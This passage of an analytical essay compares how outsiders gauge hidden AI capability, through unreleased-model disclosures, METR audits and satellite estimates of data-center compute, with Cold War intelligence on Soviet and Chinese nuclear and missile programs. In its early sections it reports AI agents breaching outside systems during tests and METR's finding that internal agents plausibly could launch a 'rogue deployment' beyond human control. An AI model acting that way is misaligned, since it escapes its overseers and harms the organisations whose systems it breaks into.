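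Outsiders also can't see how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The mathematician Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected this famous problem to be solved next. Its solution would therefore be weaker evidence of a large lead than a proof in an area where nobody else was close.

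OpenAI decides when outsiders see its unreleased results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that later in September the company announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. OpenAI did not list the problems, so mathematicians had nothing to check until October. On 26 October it claimed a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while five physicists decided what to do with them. Until the physicists release the proof, outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the claim.

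### Outsiders whom the companies let in

The four leading American developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also let an independent organisation examine their unreleased models. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot with them covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the text the models write while working through a problem. The companies also supplied non-public information, such as how they used these models internally.

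METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which it describes as a set of agents running without human knowledge. The report is evidence about real internal systems, and METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But METR published the report in May, so readers learned about the models of two or three months earlier.

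METR can examine an unreleased model only if the owner agrees. xAI has given METR access in the past but was not among the four participants. METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it runs such tests only after a model's release. A government therefore could not have learned much from METR about DeepSeek's internal models.

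Developers also publish system cards, documents that report how a model performed in safety and capability tests. A system card is normally published with the model, so outsiders can learn from it what a company had been holding back only once the model is released. A prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, would not normally get a system card.

### How long models stay internal

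Leading companies use their best models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

What this gap in time means for capability depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task that a company's best model can complete doubled every four months (an illustrative rate), a model kept back for six weeks would handle tasks about 27 percent longer than the company's public model, and one kept back for three months would handle tasks about 68 percent longer. In practice models improve in jumps, so the real difference could be much larger or close to zero.

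A company whose internal model is better than its public one is not necessarily ahead of its rivals. If two companies each hold back their best model for six weeks, both look weaker from outside than they are, and neither has gained on the other. A company that compares its own internal model with a rival's public one will tend to overestimate its own position.

Averages of such gaps are probably too low, because nobody can measure a gap until it ends. A model that a company releases after six weeks enters the average as six weeks, but one that it uses internally for a year and then replaces may never be included.

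### Cases that never surfaced

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search its records. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company was still reviewing tests back to November 2025, using about 7,000 chips to go through 50 petabytes of data. If OpenAI needs that much effort to learn what its own agents did, outsiders have probably missed a good deal of it.

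Nobody can work out from the known cases alone how many others remain unknown, because the known cases don't show what share of the total they make up. Suppose outsiders know of five episodes in which an unreleased model showed what it could do. If half of all such episodes become known, there were about five more, but if only one in ten does, there were about 45 more.

The cases that become known also differ from those that stay hidden. A break-in during a test shows that a company's containment failed, so a company with better containment and a stronger model could leave no trace. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar breaches of government systems there and found none, but that is little evidence of how good its models are. Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check the results and companies gain prestige by publishing them. If a model were mainly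 good at designing better AI models, its owner would have strong reasons to keep the results secret, and there would be no outside victim to report them.

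## Nuclear plants and missiles seen in photographs

An enrichment plant needs buildings and power lines, and a large missile needs a launch pad, whereas an AI model can stay entirely inside its owner's computers. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American analysts used photographs of these structures to estimate megawatts, numbers of launchers and dates of future tests. The photographs could show only what the owner had built, so the analysts also needed a model of how the plant or missile force worked. Their largest errors came from those models.

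### Why electricity measured enrichment

In gaseous diffusion, uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers and loses pressure at each one, so a compressor has to repressurize it before the next. Most of a plant's electricity drives these compressors, which run day and night at a steady rate. Doubling the separation doubles the pumping and therefore about doubles the power. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist, treated a plant's output as directly proportional to its electricity use.

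At the Office of Technology Assessment's rate of about 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year for a little over one megawatt, a diffusion plant drawing 1,000 megawatts could make somewhat less than 20 tonnes a year. A plant with less efficient compressors would make less, and one producing low-enriched uranium for power stations could make a much larger weight with the same electricity. An analyst who knows a plant's power draw can estimate how much separation it does, but needs other evidence to say how much of the product is bomb material.

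### A picture in a Soviet magazine

*Cold War Atomic Intel* describes how the Soviet Union hid its nuclear sites in ten closed cities, which it built in dense forest far inland and left off maps. Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs since the 1940s. In *Mission to Birch Woods* he recalls persuading an air force officer to propose sending a bomber from Iran across the Urals, the mountain region where the main sites were. The crew would then ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Arctic. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, refused permission in December 1949.

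By 1958 the CIA knew of three atomic sites in the Urals. Kyshtym made plutonium, and Verkh-Neyvinsk had a gaseous diffusion plant. The third, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was a mystery. That August Charles Reeves, an electrical engineer at the agency, noticed a photograph in *Ogonyok*, a popular Soviet magazine. According to Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, it showed dispatchers in the Sverdlovsk control room that ran the region's electricity grid, with a large diagram of the grid on the wall behind them.

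Reeves had worked in a similar room in Boston, and his job at the CIA was to find out how much electricity reached the atomic sites. The agency's economists were trying to do this by estimating all the power generated in an area and subtracting what ordinary customers used. As with subtracting known krypton-85 releases from the atmospheric total, small errors in two large numbers can be larger than the difference between them. Reeves instead tried to trace the power lines that fed each site. Their managers doubted that either method would work.

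Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters on the diagram in the photograph, and the magazine had cropped its edges. Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and knew nobody in America or Britain who could explain the symbols. He and Lowenhaupt could see small boards with rows of dots, joined by lines. They didn't know whether the diagram covered one city or the whole region, which way was north, or whether the dots stood for generators, transformers or switches.

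### Reading the diagram

Reeves first recognised the Kama hydroelectric station. Its board was unusually long because the station had 24 small generators, and its transmission lines joined it in a pattern he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.

Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. There they met a line from the South Urals power station that passed through the Shagol and Kamensk substations. Reeves followed these connections across the picture and identified four more boards. The positions showed that south was to the right and east at the top, and that the diagram covered most of the Urals.

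Reeves could then test his guess that certain dots were generators. The South Urals board had eight of them, and British engineers who visited that station in 1957 had counted eight generators. The Mid-Urals board had five, which also matched the visitors' count. Two matches would be unlikely if the dots meant something else. Later, a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals mentioned a ninth generator at the Nizhnyaya Tura power station, and the board he thought showed that station had nine dots.

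The atomic sites stood out because they had large substations in places with no city to serve. A second copy of one photograph, cropped slightly higher, showed a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk that had been cropped out of the first.

### The missing power line

The Soviet technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station to Sverdlovsk, more than 100 miles to the south, but the diagram showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. Reeves could not locate South Substation to within 20 miles. It might have been a cover name for the substation at the diffusion plant, in which case he had misread the middle of the diagram.

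He plotted every report of a power line near Sverdlovsk on a large map, using ground photographs and the accounts of returned prisoners of war. The CIA also had pictures from cameras that had drifted across the Soviet Union on balloons. One showed the lines from Kama running far south of where he expected them. South Substation therefore had to be south of Sverdlovsk, so it could not be at the diffusion plant, which was to the north. Another balloon picture showed a strip cleared through the forest, and from its width he judged that it probably carried two 110-kilovolt lines.

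The anniversary book gave the length of the first power line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk. Both lines ended at the diffusion plant there, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk. A photograph from a balloon recovered off Iceland then showed the lines bypassing the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed only to supply the two atomic sites.

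### From lines to megawatts

Reeves now knew that three 220-kilovolt lines and seven 110-kilovolt lines connected to the diffusion plant. To estimate how much power they carried, he used the rule that the power flowing into any point on a grid must equal the power flowing out. If a station generates a known amount and feeds only two customers, those customers together must be using nearly all of it. With invented loads of 200 megawatts on each 220-kilovolt line and 60 on each 110-kilovolt line, the ten lines would carry 1,020 megawatts.

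In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for Kyshtym and up to 100 megawatts for the unidentified complex. Besides the photograph, he had used, by his own rough count, 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 15 reports from visitors and former prisoners, and about 25 local photographs.

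That July a U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet defences to reach at the time, photographed two of the three sites. The substations were much as Reeves had worked out, and he had been right to treat the dots nearest the transmission lines as switches. Mistaking them for transformers would have led him to estimate each substation's load from the wrong equipment. Detailed study of the pictures suggested that his figure for Verkh-Neyvinsk was about 10 percent too high, which would put the true load at around 900 megawatts, within his stated range.

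This is impressive, with some qualifications. The U-2 figure was also an estimate by American analysts, although they worked from much better pictures. Cloud hid Kyshtym, so nobody could check the estimate Reeves was least sure of. Lowenhaupt wrote the story up for the CIA's own journal because it had ended well, and he remarked that analysts seldom get such confirmation. Similar puzzles that led to a wrong answer, or to none, are less likely to be published.

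Reeves also started with knowledge he could not have gotten from the picture. The CIA already believed that Verkh-Neyvinsk was a diffusion plant, so a load of 1,000 megawatts implied that it was producing a lot of enriched uranium. The third complex turned out to make and store nuclear weapons, which nobody could have inferred from its 100-megawatt load.

### Why centrifuges weakened the link

Centrifuges need only about a tenth to a twentieth as much electricity as diffusion, because spinning a rotor in a near-vacuum takes little energy once it is up to speed. A centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would use no more power than a small factory, so the site would have no special power station or row of large transformers to identify it.

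Even a very large centrifuge plant would be hard to identify by its power lines. It would need roughly 50 to 100 megawatts to match the output of a diffusion plant that uses 1,000 megawatts. The weapons complex at Nizhnyaya Tura used about that much without enriching any uranium, so an analyst who found such a load could not tell whether it fed centrifuges or something else.

The arithmetic also becomes unreliable when the plant could use either method. A load of 100 megawatts implies ten to twenty times as much enriched uranium from centrifuges as from diffusion. Reeves's 15 percent error would be small beside that uncertainty. Estimates from waste heat have the same problem, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat, as it does at an AI data center.

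### Counting missiles without seeing them

While Reeves was tracing power lines, other analysts were trying to count Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. The Soviet Union had successfully tested one in August 1957, before the United States had a working one, and many Americans feared that it was building a large lead, known as the "missile gap".

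In August 1960, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reported that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site. The analysts knew of the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, but had no direct evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories were making. They tried to calculate how many ICBMs Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with their assumptions to be useful. They then drew up three hypothetical Soviet programs, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA's director found 400 most plausible, the air force 700, and the army and navy 200.

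The army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that his colleagues overestimated the force because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient. He had a point if the search was thorough enough to find a large force, because failing to find one would then be more likely if the force was small.

The agencies still disagreed on this in June 1961. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they had found no launch sites outside the test range and could not be sure whether this was because there were few to find or because their coverage was poor and Soviet secrecy was good. They nevertheless estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 operational launchers, based mainly on their sense of the program's pace and their judgment of how much they had probably missed.

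The analysts thought they had reasonably good evidence for two to four missile complexes with four or six launchers each, or 8 to 24 launchers in total. The estimate of 50 to 100 assumed 10 to 15 complexes, so it relied on that judgment for most of its missiles, which would have been at sites that nobody had found. The army and navy thought even the evidence for two to four complexes was tenuous and put the force at no more than a few launchers.

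### What the satellites changed

By September the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers. This table shows how many operational ICBM launchers each group thought the Soviets had, or would have, in 1961. Its first row comes from the 1961 *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, which record the previous year's forecasts.

| Date of estimate | CIA or main estimate | Air force | Army and navy |
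|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | A few |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | No separate figure |

The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) attributes its "sharp downward revision" to new information. Censors blacked out the passages that name the sources, but the timing fits Corona, the first American photographic satellites, which began returning film in August 1960. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended that May, after a missile shot one down. The analysts also had a clandestine source, who reported that Soviet leaders wanted a less bulky missile.

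The analysts knew what to look for because they had studied the test range at Tyuratam, where the newest launch area had simple pads arranged in pairs that trucks could reach by road. In the summer of 1961 they found matching pairs under construction near Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, northeast of Moscow, and at Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. They thought Kostroma might be similar, and suspected that Plesetsk, in the far northwest, was already operational. Many places they had suspected earlier turned out to contain no missiles, and Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma had not been on their list of suspects.

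Finding no missiles in an area was as important as finding some. The analysts now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. If a dozen finished or nearly finished complexes had been spread evenly over all the likely areas, the analysts should have seen about six, but they had found almost nothing except building sites.

But the estimated number of launchers still depended on assumptions about which missile the new sites were for. The existing Soviet ICBM was very large and needed railway tracks to the pad, while the new pads had only roads. The CIA inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these missiles and wait for a smaller one, which would not be ready until the second half of 1962. It therefore concluded that the new sites added nothing to the current force. The air force thought the Soviets could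 have adapted the new pads to the old missile and would not have accepted such a long delay. It estimated 50 launchers from the same evidence.

The air force also cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that it had many missiles. This was weak evidence, because Soviet leaders gained from appearing strong whether or not they were. The CIA thought that Soviet propaganda had deliberately created an image of great ICBM strength. The owner of a hidden program usually wants outsiders to underestimate it, but the Soviet Union was hiding how few missiles it had.

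The photographs lowered some estimates, but the new evidence supported the June figure of 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe. Analysts had wrongly expected mobile units to carry these missiles to dispersed launch points. The pictures showed about 50 fixed sites with some 200 pads.

Satellites could not photograph everything they passed over. A CIA (1961) report on electricity supplies in the Urals found that cloud completely covered the area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh-Neyvinsk, the route of Reeves's missing line. Owners could also hide their activities, as India later hid test preparations from American satellites.

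### China's test site and the wrong bomb

Within three years analysts had good photographs of China's nuclear program, but they underestimated it, whereas they had overestimated Soviet missiles. In July 1963 the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) described two plants that might supply material for a bomb. They were a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou and a plant at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, which contained what analysts took to be a 30-megawatt reactor for making plutonium.

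Analysts judged what the Lanzhou plant could produce from its floor area and electricity supply. The main building was large enough to make low-enriched uranium, but they calculated that making weapon-grade uranium would take at least twice the space. Only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place, and a nearby hydroelectric station was unfinished. They concluded that the plant could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and more likely not until 1968 or 1969. So they expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, as the first American and Soviet bombs had.

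In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, in China's western desert. They also showed part of a circle, 19,600 feet across, marked on the ground around the tower, along with bunkers and instrument sites. According to the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), this was almost certainly a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months.

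The analysts nevertheless judged that a test would probably not come until after the end of 1964. They thought the Baotou reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest and that a bomb would take at least another 18 months, which meant mid-1965. They admitted it was "incongruous" to finish a test site without a bomb nearly ready. But Lop Nor was remote, China had few experts, and parts of its weapons program had already advanced at different speeds, so Chinese planners might have begun the site early to be safe.

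The odds rule shows how much depended on that explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plutonium evidence alone gave a one in five chance of a test by the end of the year, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the site would look nearly finished with probability 0.9 if a test was that close, and 0.2 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises the chance to about 53 percent. If uneven planning often led to sites being finished a year early, the 0.2 might instead be 0.6. The ratio is then 1.5, and the chance is only about 27 percent. The CIA's conclusion required something like the second case.

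The plutonium evidence was also weaker than it seemed. The analysts had photographed about half of the places in China that might suit a reactor, so they could easily have missed one. They had also estimated Baotou's starting date from construction still visible in September 1963. When they looked again, they found that its power circuits had been ready by that March.

On 15 October, the day before China exploded its bomb, the CIA abandoned its August judgment. Chamberlain (1964), in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, told the agency's deputy director that a test could come at any time and that he expected one within six to eight months. He still ruled out Lanzhou as a source of material because the plant was only partly complete.

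The State Department had been less surprised. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) reports that the Soviet ambassador had told an American diplomat in September that China could test at almost any time. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly warned that an explosion might be near. The department wanted to soften the test's effect on world opinion, and the warning would do little harm if the test came later.

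The air force then analysed the debris and found, from the differences between the fission products of uranium and plutonium, that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium. On 2 November the State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, admitted that the estimates made before the test had not anticipated this. Hughes (1964), in *The Chinese Test*, explained that analysts had felt strongly that China lacked the facilities to make weapon-grade uranium. The debris did not show which plant had made the material. The analysts could not identify another Chinese source and found it hard to imagine that the Soviets would have supplied it.

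The uranium had come from Lanzhou, which began making weapon-grade material by late 1963, according to Burr. The Defense Intelligence Agency reached the right conclusion about the plant on 24 November. The analysts had treated floor area as a firm limit, much as their predecessors had treated Soviet uranium ore. In principle, a plant with too few stages can still reach weapon grade if its operators feed the product back through the same equipment, though this takes longer. The missing transformers did not rule out a first bomb either, because enriching enough uranium for one takes only about a megawatt for a year, or perhaps several megawatts with less efficient equipment. The CIA had mostly estimated when Lanzhou could work as a finished plant, but China needed only enough uranium for one test.

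China also had a centrifuge program by October 1964, and Burr leaves open how much it contributed. In July 1963 the CIA thought it extremely unlikely that China had any way other than diffusion to make enriched uranium in quantity. If the CIA had been wrong about that too, no hydroelectric station or row of 38 transformers would have shown where the centrifuges were.

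## Measuring AI data centers from satellite images and power

The CIA had accurate photographs of the Lanzhou plant but misjudged it because its analysts were wrong about how China would use the building. Estimating the compute in an AI data center from overhead images poses a similar problem. The images show only the outside of the building, so analysts have to use a model to infer the rest.

AI data centers are at least easier to measure than centrifuge plants, because analysts can work from the cooling equipment that stands outdoors.

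### From a picture to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation estimates a data center's computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, from satellite images. Analysts usually start with news stories, company announcements, social media posts and other people's databases to narrow the search to a county or town. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. A factory or warehouse is unlikely to have all three.

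The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* surveys the method. In it, a trained image analyst doubts that anyone could reliably find these sites without already knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. At this stage, analysts would therefore probably miss a site that nobody has mentioned in public, however good the later measurements were.

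Once they have found a site, the analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. For this they need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which work by evaporating water, and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because that was far too much for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have looked plausible.

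Epoch AI uses a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Equipment with larger or more fans can remove more heat. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building gives the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

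Epoch AI warns that true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, because the heat a unit removes depends on how its owner runs it. Errors were smaller where the analysts had another figure to compare with, and the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of that figure. The analysts think 80 percent of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference figures, and its largest error was bigger before the adjustment.

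The next step gives IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that a whole site draws 1.2 times its IT power at peak if a company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The cooling capacity should be between IT power and total power, so the Omaha building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 megawatts. An error in the overhead therefore affects the estimate much less than an error in the cooling capacity.

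Nobody can see the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from the date. It estimates which chips each company has been buying and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. A Microsoft building that opened by the middle of 2025 would thus contain Nvidia's B200. The number of chips follows from

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

where the overheads cover the other parts of the servers and the equipment that connects them. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74. Finally, it adds up the peak speed of all the chips in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that it believes most leading training runs use, and divides by the speed of one H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

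In an invented example, a data center has ten cooling towers that can each remove 22 megawatts of heat. If total power is 1.1 times IT power, that gives 200 megawatts of IT power. If each chip uses 1 kilowatt, or 1.74 with overheads, the building holds about 115,000 chips. If each chip matches 2.5 H100s, the total is about 287,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip used the same power but matched only one H100, the total would be about 115,000, and the satellite image would look the same.

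A company's own chip count is better evidence, but it can be misleading. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 chips. Nvidia also tends to list on its data sheets a speed that chips reach only when they can skip over zeros in the data, twice the speed that applies to most work.

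Combining several kinds of evidence about a site can narrow the estimate of its power. For OpenAI's data center at Abilene, Epoch AI made six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from direct reports of the power supply and others from the cooling and chip models, so a mistake in the cooling model would not have affected them all.

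### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method for Epoch AI to a campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, had not hidden the campus. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, but outsiders did not know how much compute the campus held.

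The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In an August 2026 image, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the South zone had many more cooling units. Because AI servers need much more cooling than ordinary ones, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left them out.

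This is a good inference, though it depends on Huawei having finished installing the cooling. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the image is less likely to have been taken partway through installation in the North zone. Huawei could still add cooling towers there later. Company documents also describe servers on the campus designed mainly for training and running large models, which is further evidence that much of the site is for AI.

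Four buildings appeared complete, two in the West zone and two in the South, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI checked this estimate against the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The generators are a weaker check, because owners sometimes install less backup power than a site's peak demand.

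Capacity is only what the buildings could support, so the analysts also looked for signs that equipment was running. One picture showed what seemed to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured smears around some of the fans, which appear because the blades move in the short time between a satellite camera's recordings of different colours. Cars had also appeared outside one of the buildings. In March 2026 that building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and the analysts saw no vapour, so they did not count it as running at full capacity until May.

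Epoch AI judged that three of the four buildings were operating by August. The fourth showed no activity then. It passed a completion step in September, according to a local government notice, and Epoch AI expects it to start in December. The November estimate relies on pictures taken in August, so it would miss a building that opened in October.

To allow for racks that are not full, Epoch AI applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent, which reduces its power estimate for all four buildings from 286 to 216 megawatts. The three operating buildings account for 170 of those megawatts. The occupancy rate describes the whole Horinger New Area, the development district around the campus, and Huawei's AI buildings might be fuller or emptier. If their racks were full, the estimate of operating compute would rise by about a third.

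Cottier and Bye used the opening dates and Huawei's estimated chip sales to infer that the operating buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older Ascend 910B. A 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The upper end of that interval is nearly four times the lower end, so the study is too imprecise to show whether Horinger is slightly larger or smaller than other big Chinese sites. For example, Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, which is within the interval for Horinger. The interval is narrow enough for comparison with the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 had about 1.11 million H100-equivalents in early November, according to Epoch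 AI data cited in the Russian article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). Horinger had about 7 percent as many, and would have had less than 13 percent even at the upper end of its interval, 141,000.

### The same power with other chips

Huawei makes its own chips, so it is reasonable to assume it uses them at Horinger. An observer who knew only the power would have to guess which chips the site used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. At a slightly more cautious 1.3 kilowatts each, the 170 megawatts in the operating buildings would supply about 131,000 H100s.

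The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Huawei's for the same electricity, according to Xataka. The table gives the H100-equivalents that each choice of chip implies. The Huawei figure in the last row and all the Nvidia figures come from simple scaling of the estimates above.

| Buildings counted | IT power | Huawei Ascend | Nvidia H100 | Latest Nvidia chips |
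|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three operating | 170 MW | 81,000 | 131,000 | About 200,000 |
| All four, at 76% occupancy | 216 MW | 104,000 | 166,000 | About 260,000 |
| All four, full | 286 MW | 138,000 | 220,000 | About 345,000 |

Dividing all 286 megawatts by the power of an H100 gives 220,000 chips, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number operating. In proportional terms, about half of that gap comes from using the H100's power for the chips, and the rest from counting an idle building and empty racks.

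Picking the wrong chip can therefore cause an error as large as the cooling model's worst case. That error is still much smaller than the uncertainty about an enrichment plant that might use either diffusion or centrifuges. But an owner can conceal the chip type without altering the building. If a company had obtained Nvidia chips that outsiders did not know about, the roof would look the same, so the estimate partly depends on records of chip sales.

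### Power supplies, permits and heat

Satellite pictures can reveal electrical equipment as well as cooling. In July 2024 the Memphis power utility published a picture of the site of Colossus, xAI's older data center there, with two substations marked, one for 8 megawatts and one planned for 150. The Federation of American Scientists survey identified a third substation in later pictures, about the same size as the planned one, and inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. This is consistent with the utility's announcement in May 2025 that xAI wanted 150 megawatts more. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates for the whole site were much less precise than the utility's figures, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published figure of 300.

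Tracing the grid, as Reeves did in the Urals, works less well where a data center makes its own power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put gas turbines across the border from Tennessee, in Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. A study of Tennessee's power lines would miss the turbines, but an analyst can count their exhaust stacks, and in the United States they require permits.

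American permits often disclose details that satellite images can't show. An air quality permit lists each diesel generator and its capacity, and an application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch AI also uses tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers. These documents show what an owner planned, which can change. Their availability also depends on local rules, so an analyst may find a full set for a site in Texas and none for one elsewhere.

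Comparing permits with pictures can show that an owner has built more than it declared, even if nobody outside knows what its chips are doing. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus. In April 2025 photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and the Federation of American Scientists survey found 12 in October.

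Owners also exaggerate. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch AI replied that the cooling equipment could support only about 350 megawatts, which even in winter was too little for the 550,000 Nvidia chips the site was supposed to run. Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data center in Ajman were complete. Pictures from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork looked nearly complete only in August. The Federation of American Scientists survey allows that Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But companies competing for customers and investors have reasons to look bigger than they are, much as Soviet leaders did with their missiles.

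Thermal imaging may help show when a data center starts operating. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. A British company, SatVu, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out a warm substation or a group of chillers. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat can reveal that a site is operating days or weeks before its owner announces it. SatVu sells these images and gives no figures for how often its readings are correct. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, where the chips give off heat without running AI.

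### Fifteen months at Ulanqab

Developers can build an AI data center in less time than passes between two good satellite images of an area that nobody is watching closely. In November 2026 Al Jazeera's open-source investigations unit published satellite imagery of the Galaxy Campus, which the Chinese company Envision is developing at Ulanqab. According to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, an Arabic report on the investigation, the site was farmland and a small village in July 2025. About 15 months later the first phase was in service and the rest was under construction. The main building has 120,000 square metres of floor space.

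The pictures are good evidence of the speed of construction but much weaker evidence of compute. Reports of the planned capacity differ. Envision (2026) describes a campus that will grow to more than two gigawatts and support a million AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that SemiAnalysis researchers, who visited in September, gave a target of 800 megawatts of IT power by the end of 2027. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a million chips would need 1,500 megawatts, which would fit within the two-gigawatt plan but exceed the 2027 target.

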